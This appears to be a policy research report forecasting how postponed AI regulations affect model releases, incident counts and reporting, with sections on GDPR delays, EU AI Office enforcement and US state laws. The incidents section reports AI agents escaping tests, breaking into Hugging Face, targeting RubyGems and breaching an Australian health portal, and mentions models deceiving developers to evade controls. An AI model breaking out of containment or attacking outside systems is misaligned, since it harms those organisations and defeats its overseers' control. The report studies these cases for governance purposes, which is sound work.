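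The researchers judged the most likely main reason for each case from public sources, and they describe the result as tentative. Much of the public information about a late launch comes from the company itself, and a company that lobbies against EU rules gains by blaming them. Blaming a regulator is also less embarrassing than admitting that a product wasn't finished. A company that fears a dispute with a regulator may keep quiet about a real legal problem, but the bias toward blaming regulation is probably larger, so 56 of 68 is more likely too high than too low.

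The comparison between the EU and Britain is more convincing because it relies less on what companies say. Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged after leaving the EU, yet companies delayed or withheld roughly 16 more releases in the EU than in Britain. The researchers attribute this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Meta's training plans fit that explanation. The company paused training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, after the Irish and British regulators raised concerns. It resumed in Britain that September and in the EU only the following spring. The EU's greater number of languages and authorities may also account for some of the gap.

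The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed model releases, but it covers very little of the Act's life. The duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and nobody could be fined for breaching them during that time. A company worried about fines would have had little reason to hold back a model before August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later. Still, the ten months provide some evidence about the effect of duties without fines. Companies could have held models back in anticipation of enforcement, as developers may have done with new apps before the GDPR, but there is no sign that they did.

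In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or Britain. If they made 30 releases in that time and each had still faced an 11 percent chance of delay, the chance of seeing no delays would be about 3 percent, so the improvement is probably real. It had also been under way for some time. The study suggests that the companies have built up their compliance teams and have more to gain from selling everywhere, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies.

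In 2026, only selected organisations got access to some of the most powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. American export controls then forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its widely available model, Fable, until 1 July. The researchers conclude that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

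John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should weigh delayed access when they design AI rules. To do that, they would also need estimates of what Europeans lose when a model arrives late and whether the wait prevents any harm, but the study only counts late models.

### Which incidents regulators heard about

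OpenAI's agents caused several incidents in the spring and summer of 2026, when the duty to report serious incidents applied but the Commission could not yet penalise anyone for ignoring it.

| Incident | When | What OpenAI told regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used a German-language website as a message board | Spring 2026 | Accounts conflict |
| Agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of software | May 2026 | No formal report to the AI Office by mid-September |
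| An agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | June 2026 | Australia's government learned of it in September |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July 2026 | Reported to the AI Office |

The EU entries rely on Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), which quotes a Commission spokesperson. Independent security researchers, not OpenAI, made the RubyGems case public and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly found flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

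Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that OpenAI filed a report about the German website, while Euractiv writes that it did not. Both seem to rely on the same Commission statement from early September. Euractiv is more likely to be right, because it dealt with the Commission directly and published ten days later.

Companies have room to choose because the duty's threshold is high. The Act uses the same definition of a serious incident here as for high-risk systems, and Hennis points out that a disused website full of agents' messages is hard to fit into that definition. The code of practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description well. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was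 reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

If an agent escapes from a test but causes no damage, that is a near miss. Hennis notes that the Act never mentions near misses, while the code requires companies to consider them when they reassess their safety measures. A company can therefore meet its obligations by recording a near miss internally without telling anyone. Aviation regulators collect near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. A regulator that receives reports of only the worst AI incidents will have few cases to learn from.

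The reports also need enough detail to show why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes into flaws in how developers built the agent, circumstances such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page, and errors in the agent's own reasoning. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the log of what the agent did, details of the system and its tools, and the reasoning the agent wrote down as it worked. The same actions could come from an agent that misread its task or from one that understood it and ignored a limit, and the remedies would be quite different. Public databases rarely have any of this information, because companies contribute voluntarily and the material is sensitive.

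OpenAI has since begun publishing cases itself, and in September it announced an internal framework for reporting misbehaviour faster. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). So the public learned of a typical case three to five months after it happened.

The count of nineteen includes only the incidents one company chose to describe. It can't be compared with another company's count, and it can't be converted to an incident rate without the number of agents at work. Anthropic has disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Readers can't tell from this disclosure whether Anthropic's agents misbehave less often than OpenAI's, or whether Anthropic looks less hard or publishes less. A company that publishes freely will look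 worse than a competitor that publishes little, which is an argument for requiring all companies to report.

In the Medicare case, the duty to report fell on the wrong party. Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and here the developer had the records. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

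### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office moved quickly once it had powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Its questions to developers cover outside testing, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

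*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. On that schedule, the investigations would open about five months after the powers began and 17 months after the duties did. The first GDPR fines over cookies took two and a half years, but an investigation is only the first step and may not lead to a fine.

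The cases may fail because the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a laboratory. According to Stanciuc, the Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Legislators wrote that limit with planned trials in mind, but an agent loose on other organisations' computers is plainly no longer confined to a laboratory. If the companies' reading of the exemption prevails, the duties will not apply at the stage when the worst known incidents occurred.

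Staffing is the other constraint. The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Investigations that open in December or January will fall just within that period.

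### Three American states and the same few companies

American states are introducing similar duties at different times, which looks like the staggered rollout researchers hope for. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect in January 2027.

Most frontier AI laws require developers to publish a safety framework, assess dangerous capabilities and take measures to prevent catastrophe, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Washington think tank CSIS. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, and its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois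 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Comparing the states will reveal very little about safety, because the same few developers operate in all of them. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a precaution it takes for California protects New Yorkers just as well. If California's law led a developer to cut its incidents from 20 in 2025 to 12 in 2026, the fall would be the same for users in both states. A difference-in-differences comparison would give (12 − 20) − (12 − 20) = 0, showing no effect even though the law prevented eight incidents.

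It is also hard to say where an AI incident happens. A robotaxi crash happens at a known location, and American researchers could study breach notification laws because identity theft victims live in a particular state. When an AI agent in a data centre breaks into a platform used worldwide, there is no sensible way to assign the incident to California or New York.

Comparing large developers with those below the revenue threshold, as economists did for the American audit rule, doesn't work either. Only a few companies are near the threshold, and the large ones differ from the small ones in almost everything that affects safety.

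Reporting speed is easier to study. From January 2027, a company will have 15 days to report an incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York. If a company took two weeks to tell California about incidents in 2026 and takes three days in 2027, New York's shorter deadline is the most likely reason, because the companies and the kinds of incident would be roughly the same in both years. Researchers could measure this only if California published how long each report took. The state's emergency office must issue yearly summaries from 2027, but the law requires them to be anonymous and aggregated, so they might not include reporting times.

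Even a complete record would miss some of the cases that worried people most in 2026. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and would be hard to fit into that definition, so a developer could leave such an incident out and still comply fully with the law.

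## Forecasting AI deployment and AI incidents from these cases

The eight cases give forecasts about AI rules a starting point.

| Case | What came late | Conditions and exemptions | Deployment | Incidents | Reporting | Later enforcement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Large fines, by about three years | No exemption for existing practices | Websites cut vendors at the deadline, then added them back; fewer new apps | Unknown | British breach reports quadrupled | Slow, then billions of euros | Good on websites, poor on harm |
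| EU medical devices | New devices by one year, old ones by up to four and a half | Old devices stay on sale if the design stays the same | Old devices stayed available | No usable data | Incident database still missing | Reform under way before the transition ends | Good on certificates, poor on harm |
| Self-driving cars (US) | Permits in lenient states, federal driving rules | Staged permits in California, few conditions elsewhere | California's permits cost Waymo about a year | Waymo well below human drivers; one death in an Uber test | Compulsory since 2021, lighter since 2025 | Cruise suspended in 22 days | Good for Waymo, thin for others |
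| Train control (US) | Deadline, by up to five years | Hardware in place by 2018 to earn the last two years | Passenger railroads stalled for a year | One to six avoidable deaths, compared with a realistic earlier finish | Quarterly progress reports | Final deadline held | The best on harm |
| Trucks (US) | Penalties for missing electronic logs, by three and a half months | Old trucks exempt from emission standards | 30,000 to 100,000 trucks bought early in 2006–07 | Small carriers' crashes rose after the log rule | Fewer hours violations | Strict from April 2018 | Good on purchases, fair on crashes |
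| Company reporting | US audits by five years, EU reports by two | Small companies exempt | Some US firms stayed small on purpose | Weak controls went unreported | Under 7% volunteered for audits | None for most firms | Good on costs and volunteering |
| High-risk AI rules | EU duties by 12 to 16 months, Colorado's by 11 | EU exempts systems already on sale; Colorado had no such exemption | Too early to see | No record | Duty to report slipped too | Colorado replaced its law | Weak |
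| General-purpose AI duties | EU fines, by one year | Older models have until 2027 | No sign that the AI Act held back releases | Several break-ins by AI agents | Patchy | Formal requests within three weeks | Fair on releases, weak on incidents |

In almost every case, the evidence on deployment is better than the evidence on harm. Researchers could count the vendors on a web page or the trucks sold in a month, but only the railway investigators could identify which deaths an earlier rule would have prevented. Forecasts of AI launches can therefore use the effect sizes from these cases, while forecasts of AI incidents have to rely much more on assumptions.

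### Where AI differs

AI products change much faster than trucks or hip implants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would double four times during the EU's 16-month postponement, and agents on sale in December 2027 could handle tasks 16 times as long as those on sale in August 2026. The risk people face when the delay ends may be quite different from the one legislators considered when they chose it.

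Software updates also weaken the case for long notice periods. American railroads had to fit equipment to about 23,000 freight locomotives, whereas a vendor can add logging to every copy of a hiring tool overnight. But the vendor can change the tool's behavior just as quickly after someone has assessed it, so the incident rate can jump without any new product going on sale.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80 percent of AI deployments. A fault in one of these models could cause incidents in thousands of products in the same week. Many forecasting models treat incidents as independent, which produces a fairly narrow range around the average. For AI, forecasters should instead expect quiet months and occasional very bad ones.

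There is also little data on exposure. Waymo publishes its mileage, but no vendor has to say how many job applicants its software ranked last year.

### How often a postponed rule changes again

The EU has already moved the start dates of its rules for high-risk AI once. The next table lists 12 other rules whose start dates governments fixed in law and then moved, which can help estimate the chance of another change. Half appear earlier in this report, and the rest are well-known examples from finance, tax, health and trade. One of the 12 is the EU's deforestation regulation, which bars the sale of coffee, beef, timber and other goods from recently cleared forest.

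| Rule | First postponed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of small US companies' controls | 2004 | Five more postponements, then cancelled |
| EU capital rules for insurers (Solvency II) | 2012 | Postponed again, started in 2016 |
| New US medical billing codes (ICD-10) | 2012 | Postponed again, started in 2015 |
| US calorie labels on menus | 2015 | Two more postponements, started in 2018 |
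| EU medical devices | 2020 | Postponed again in 2023 |
| EU laboratory tests | 2022 | Postponed again in 2024 |
| EU deforestation regulation | 2024 | Postponed again in 2025, with lighter duties |
| EU sustainability reports | 2025 | Most waiting companies exempted |
| Colorado AI law | 2025 | Replaced by a narrower law |
| US train control | 2015 | Held |
| EU trading rules (MiFID II) | 2016 | Held |
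| British tax rules for contractors | 2020 | Held |

Nine of the 12 rules changed again, or 75 percent. Governments postponed seven of the nine a second time and cut the other two.

The 75 percent is almost certainly too high, because a rule that is delayed repeatedly makes the news each time, while a rule that is delayed once and then starts on schedule soon stops getting coverage. If a list like this is only a third as likely to include a rule delayed once as a rule delayed repeatedly, the three that started on schedule represent nine, and the rate falls to 9 out of 18, or 50 percent. If it is only a fifth as likely, they represent fifteen, and the rate falls to 9 out of 24, or 38 percent.

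With only twelve cases, even an unbiased list would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47 to 91 percent. The cases are also not independent, since the two EU medical laws relied on the same overstretched certifiers. A reasonable range for the base rate is 35 to 75 percent, with 50 percent as a working figure.

Rules that were delayed again often depended on something firms could not supply themselves, such as a certifier's approval or a government computer system. The high-risk AI duties are vulnerable to further delay for the same reason while most of the technical standards are missing.

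### How an incident reaches a database

Most public counts of AI incidents come from the news, so an incident has to pass several stages before anyone counts it. Suppose that hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 older applicants. Someone has to notice that a rejection looks odd, and then connect it to the software. An outlet has to publish the story. Finally, a database has to find the article and recognise it as an AI incident. If 10 percent of cases pass the first stage, half of those pass the second, a fifth the third and half the last, the database records

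1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 incidents.

If journalists then become twice as interested in AI, the database records 10, although nothing has changed for the applicants.

Companies that monitor their own systems closely also miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

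The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the largest public count of AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage may create a second entry. On 4 December 2026 it had two entries about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

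Late reports cause a different error by making the most recent months look safer than they were. Epidemiologists correct for this with "nowcasting", which scales up recent counts according to how long past reports took to arrive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies the method to self-driving cars, where media reports arrived an average of 170 days after the incident. A few very late reports pull that average up. If the delays follow a lognormal curve with the paper's fitted values, half of the reports arrive within 17 days, 59 percent within 30 days and 74 percent within 90. A forecaster who has found 10 incidents that happened a month ago should expect the final number to be about 17 (10 ÷ 0.59).

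Human editors review each case in the AI Incident Database and also work through old material, which adds another source of delay. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new records from November 2025 to January 2026 and 109 in the following three months. The next batch, from May to July, had 148, an increase of more than a third. However, AI Incident Database (2026) warns that some of these records came from a systematic search of older reporting, including a cluster from Kosovo, and don't measure how often harm occurred.

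Correcting for delay cannot fix a count that misses most events. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while California's compulsory reports reached 22 in a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. Shifting one series by up to six months raised it only to 0.20. A forecast of California's collisions based on news stories would have been barely better than a guess.

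### Dividing by use

A forecaster still has to divide incidents by exposure. Where nobody publishes exposure, researchers use a proxy, something measurable that should grow with it. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the "stars" that programmers give to eight popular tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halves the weight of each star after two years. With adjustments for stars and public interest, the risk signal shifts upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surges. Stars are a crude proxy, though, because a fraud gang needs only one copy of a tool to make thousands of fakes.

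Trout and colleagues made a broader estimate for general-purpose AI by combining several measures of incidents and several of usage. Between 2023 and 2025 their incident index grew 3.8-fold and their usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the data sources. This is encouraging, but the incident index includes counts of accounts that AI companies banned and content they removed, and these counts rise when a company gets better at catching misuse. The lead author also works for a firm that underwrites AI risk.

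The most careful worked example covers a single harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, self-harm when American users seek support about it. It starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and combines this with user numbers and OpenAI's tests of its models' replies.

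| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | ×9.6 |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | ×3 |

The OECD entries alone show an almost tenfold rise, but estimated harm rose by only about two thirds, and estimated harm per conversation fell. These estimates apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, which may be more harmful. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for rough errors in their inputs, their model gave a 59 percent chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a 32 percent chance that the data were inconclusive.

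### The January 2025 projection

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, made an early attempt to forecast how many AI incidents and hazards the OECD monitor will record. They started from its monthly counts for January 2018 to October 2024, which had climbed from about 20 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. They extended the series to 2030 with exponential smoothing, which gives recent months the most weight. The monthly count reaches about 1,000 by 2030 in their middle scenario and more than 2,500 in the worst case. In the best case, strong regulation brings it down after 2025.

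OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 entries on 14 September 2026, 18,935 on 10 November and 19,660 on 5 December. That is about 25 new entries a day, or 750 a month. Assuming the series started from about 600 a month in late 2024, a straight line to 1,000 at the end of 2030 passes 735 in November 2026, while steady growth towards 2,500 would have reached about 970 by then. The current rate is therefore roughly in line with the middle scenario, and the decline in the best case has not appeared.

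This success deserves little credit because the OECD began using language models to sort entries in November 2024, one month after the projection's data ended, and started re-sorting its older entries the same way. Cebrian and colleagues were in effect forecasting a series that no longer exists. The running total may also have grown partly because the OECD added older events.

Another problem is that the monitor counts hazards as well as incidents. Five of the eight entries dated 5 December 2026 were hazards, including a speech by the head of MI6 and a security fund set up by a cryptocurrency exchange. Without hazards, the numbers are much lower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 435 incidents for January 2026, the highest month to that point, and an average of 326 over six months. It also reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in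 2025. Reported incidents were clearly rising, but the OECD notes on its monitor that they had fallen as a share of all AI news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses such shares, which is a sensible way to remove the general growth in AI coverage, though it measures journalists' attention rather than harm.

The data also don't show that strong rules would produce the best case, because exponential smoothing uses only past counts. The scenario descriptions suggest a stronger link to regulation than the method supports.

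### Earlier forecasts about the EU delay

Before July 2026, officials made several predictions that events have since tested. The last row of the table is about medical devices, and is included because it shows how an official forecast of a shortage turned out.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| European standards for high-risk AI ready by April 2025, later August 2025 | One standard published by October 2026 | Wrong twice |
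| Commission spokesman, July 2025: no pause | Commission proposed a postponement that November | Wrong |
| Commission, November 2025: duties start by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest | Legislators fixed those dates | Right |
| Roccia, early in the negotiations: companies might not know the outcome until May | Provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 | Right |
| Commission, January 2023: about 7,000 device certificates by May 2024 | About 8,400, judging by the surveys before and after | Too low by a sixth |

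Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. None of these officials gave a probability. If the spokesman's flat denial meant a 5 percent chance of a delay, it scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. That may be unfair, because admitting that the Commission was considering a pause would have encouraged companies to stop preparing, but this is also a reason not to treat such a denial as a forecast.

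The Commission's success in November 2025 is also less impressive because it wrote the proposal that legislators were negotiating over. Its error on device certificates is more useful. It assumed that certifiers would keep working at the same pace, but they sped up as the deadline approached. A forecast that extends today's slow progress on AI standards to December 2027 could be too pessimistic for the same reason.

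Forecasting platforms avoid some of these problems because they ask many people for probabilities on a precisely worded question. For example, Good Judgment Open (2026) ran a question for the drug company Roche on how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD would record from February to May 2026. The question specified the data source and the filter. A question on the EU delay could be just as exact: on 1 December 2027, will Annex III duties still be due to start the next day?

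### Will the EU change the rules again?

Forecasting the high-risk duties starts with estimating the chance that the EU will adopt a law by 1 December 2027 that postpones the Annex III duties again or cuts a substantial part of them. The base rate is 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1.

Those odds need two adjustments, both based on judgment. Most standards are still missing, which multiplies the odds by perhaps 1.3. Three other facts together multiply them by perhaps 0.4: only a year is left, the providers of most Annex III systems can assess themselves without a certifier, and the incidents of 2026 have made another delay harder to defend. The adjusted odds are 1 × 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52, a probability of 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or 34 percent. A base rate of 35 percent would give 22 percent, and a base rate of 75 percent would give 61 percent.

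Seven of the nine later changes in the table of postponed rules were further postponements. Splitting the 34 percent chance of a change in the same proportion gives about 26 percent for a new date and 8 percent for a cut that keeps the date. The duties for products, due in August 2028, are more likely to change because many of them need certifiers and legislators have eight more months to act. An even chance of a change seems about right for them.

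These probabilities will change a lot over the next few months. The last amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, but the EU passed its 2023 extension for medical devices in about ten weeks, so a proposal could come as late as September 2027. If the Commission publishes one before then, the chance of a new date should rise above 80 percent. If it hasn't published one by the start of October, the chance should fall below 5 percent.

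A single outcome can count against a probability but can't prove it wrong. If the date moves, the 26 percent forecast scores 0.55, much worse than a 50 percent forecast would. If the date holds, it scores 0.07. A better test is to apply the same method to every rule that the EU postpones from now on, including those that get little attention. If far fewer than a third of them change again, the base rate was too high.

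### Launches before December 2027

I assume that vendors launch 50 new Annex III systems a month in the EU. Nobody knows the real number, but it doesn't affect the percentages.

AI launches will probably stay on their existing trend for most of the delay. The study of 375 model releases found no strong evidence that the AI Act had held any back, so postponing some of its duties should not cause a surge in launches. Launches may rise in the last few months, because the exemption for systems already on sale gives companies a reason to launch before the rules apply.

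In an ordinary autumn, vendors would launch 150 systems between September and November, and another 300 over the following six months. If vendors launch 20 percent of those 300 early to beat the deadline, launches rise to 210 in the autumn of 2027, 40 percent above normal, and fall to 240 over the next six months, 20 percent below normal. The autumn rise is 10 percent if they launch only 5 percent early, and 80 percent if they launch 40 percent early.

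The shift assumed here, little more than one month, is smaller than the rush before the 2007 truck standard, when buyers brought forward the equivalent of two to seven months of sales. The main reason is that a haulage firm could order an existing truck early, while an AI vendor has to finish its product first.

The rush matters much less than the postponement. At 50 launches a month, vendors will release 800 exempt systems in the 16 months that the amendment added, and the rush will add another 60.

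This forecast is wrong if launches in autumn 2027 are less than 10 percent above trend, or if they jump and no dip follows, which would point to ordinary growth. If legislators move the date again before that autumn, the rush should move with it, judging by truck orders. To check these predictions, researchers need a baseline, which they could build now from vendors' dated product announcements, starting with hiring and credit software, where products are easy to find.

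### Incidents and reports after December 2027

The last step needs the most assumptions, and the cases offer only loose guidance for each of them:

- **Incidents.** Without any duties, high-risk systems would cause 1,000 serious incidents in the year from December 2027. The figure is invented and serves as a scale.
- **Growth.** Use grows by 50 percent a year and incidents per use fall by 25 percent, so incidents rise by 12.5 percent. Both changes are slower than those that Trout and colleagues estimate for general-purpose AI.
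- **Coverage.** Systems that must comply account for 15 percent of incidents in the first year, 40 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third, before any reduction from the duties.
- **Effect of the duties.** Compliance prevents 20 percent of incidents. American breach notification laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent, and Gandjour's model of the EU device rules assumed a 75 percent cut in device-related deaths.
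- **Reporting.** Providers report 5 percent of the incidents they should in the first year, 7.5 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. One estimate for medical devices is 0.5 percent, while robotaxi companies report nearly everything. Rejected job applicants seldom learn why, so hiring tools should be closer to the devices.

To estimate the effect of the postponement, assume that coverage would have grown along the same path from August 2026, 16 months earlier.

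| | Aug 2026–Nov 2027 | Year to Nov 2028 | Year to Nov 2029 | Year to Nov 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with no duties | 1,160 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 1,266 |
| Covered, original dates | 19% | 47% | 64% | 76% |
| Covered, postponed dates | 0% | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Incidents, original dates | 1,116 | 906 | 981 | 1,074 |
| Incidents, postponed dates | 1,160 | 970 | 1,035 | 1,114 |
| Extra incidents from the delay | 44 | 64 | 54 | 40 |
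| Reports, postponed dates | 0 | 6 | 27 | 61 |

The delay adds about 200 incidents by November 2030, or nearly 5 percent. More than three quarters of them happen after the delay has ended, because systems launched during it remain exempt. If legislators had kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption, the delay would add only about 44. The total depends heavily on how well the duties work. If they prevent 6 percent of incidents, the delay adds about 60, and if they prevent half, it adds about 500.

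The number of reports tells a very different story from the number of incidents. Between the first and third years, incidents rise by 15 percent and reports tenfold. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Incidents, third year against first | Reports, third year against first |
|---|---|---|
| None | ×1.1 | ×10 |
| Use doubles every year | ×2.0 | ×18 |
| Incidents per use fall by 45% a year, as in the chatbot example | ×0.6 | ×5 |
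| Reporting stays at 5% | ×1.1 | ×5 |
| Regulators treat most model changes as significant, so coverage goes from 40% to 80% | ×1.2 | ×5 |

Reports rise at least fivefold in every row, while incidents may fall by 40 percent or double. Growth in reports is therefore the safer forecast, but it would be a poor guide to whether high-risk AI is getting more dangerous.

The forecast of reports will be wrong if the count for the year to November 2030 is less than three times the count for the year to November 2028. That could happen if nervous providers report everything in the first year, as firms seem to have done with data breaches under the GDPR. It could also happen if regulators' responses discourage further reports. In simulations by Cebrian and colleagues, supervisors who dealt with the most serious reports first risked neglecting problems that ordinary users raised and discouraging those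 users from reporting again. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not require authorities to consolidate the reports or share them with the public, so the forecast can be checked only if the Commission chooses to release totals.

Estimating the true number of incidents requires data that does not depend on the reporting duty. For hiring tools, researchers could send matched pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age or sex, and repeat the test every year from 2027. If the gap in how the tools treat the paired applicants widens, the assumption that each use becomes safer is wrong. Researchers should also compare exempt tools with tools that have to comply. If the gap is equally large in both groups after two or three years, the duties are preventing very little, and the estimate of 200 extra incidents from the delay is far too high.
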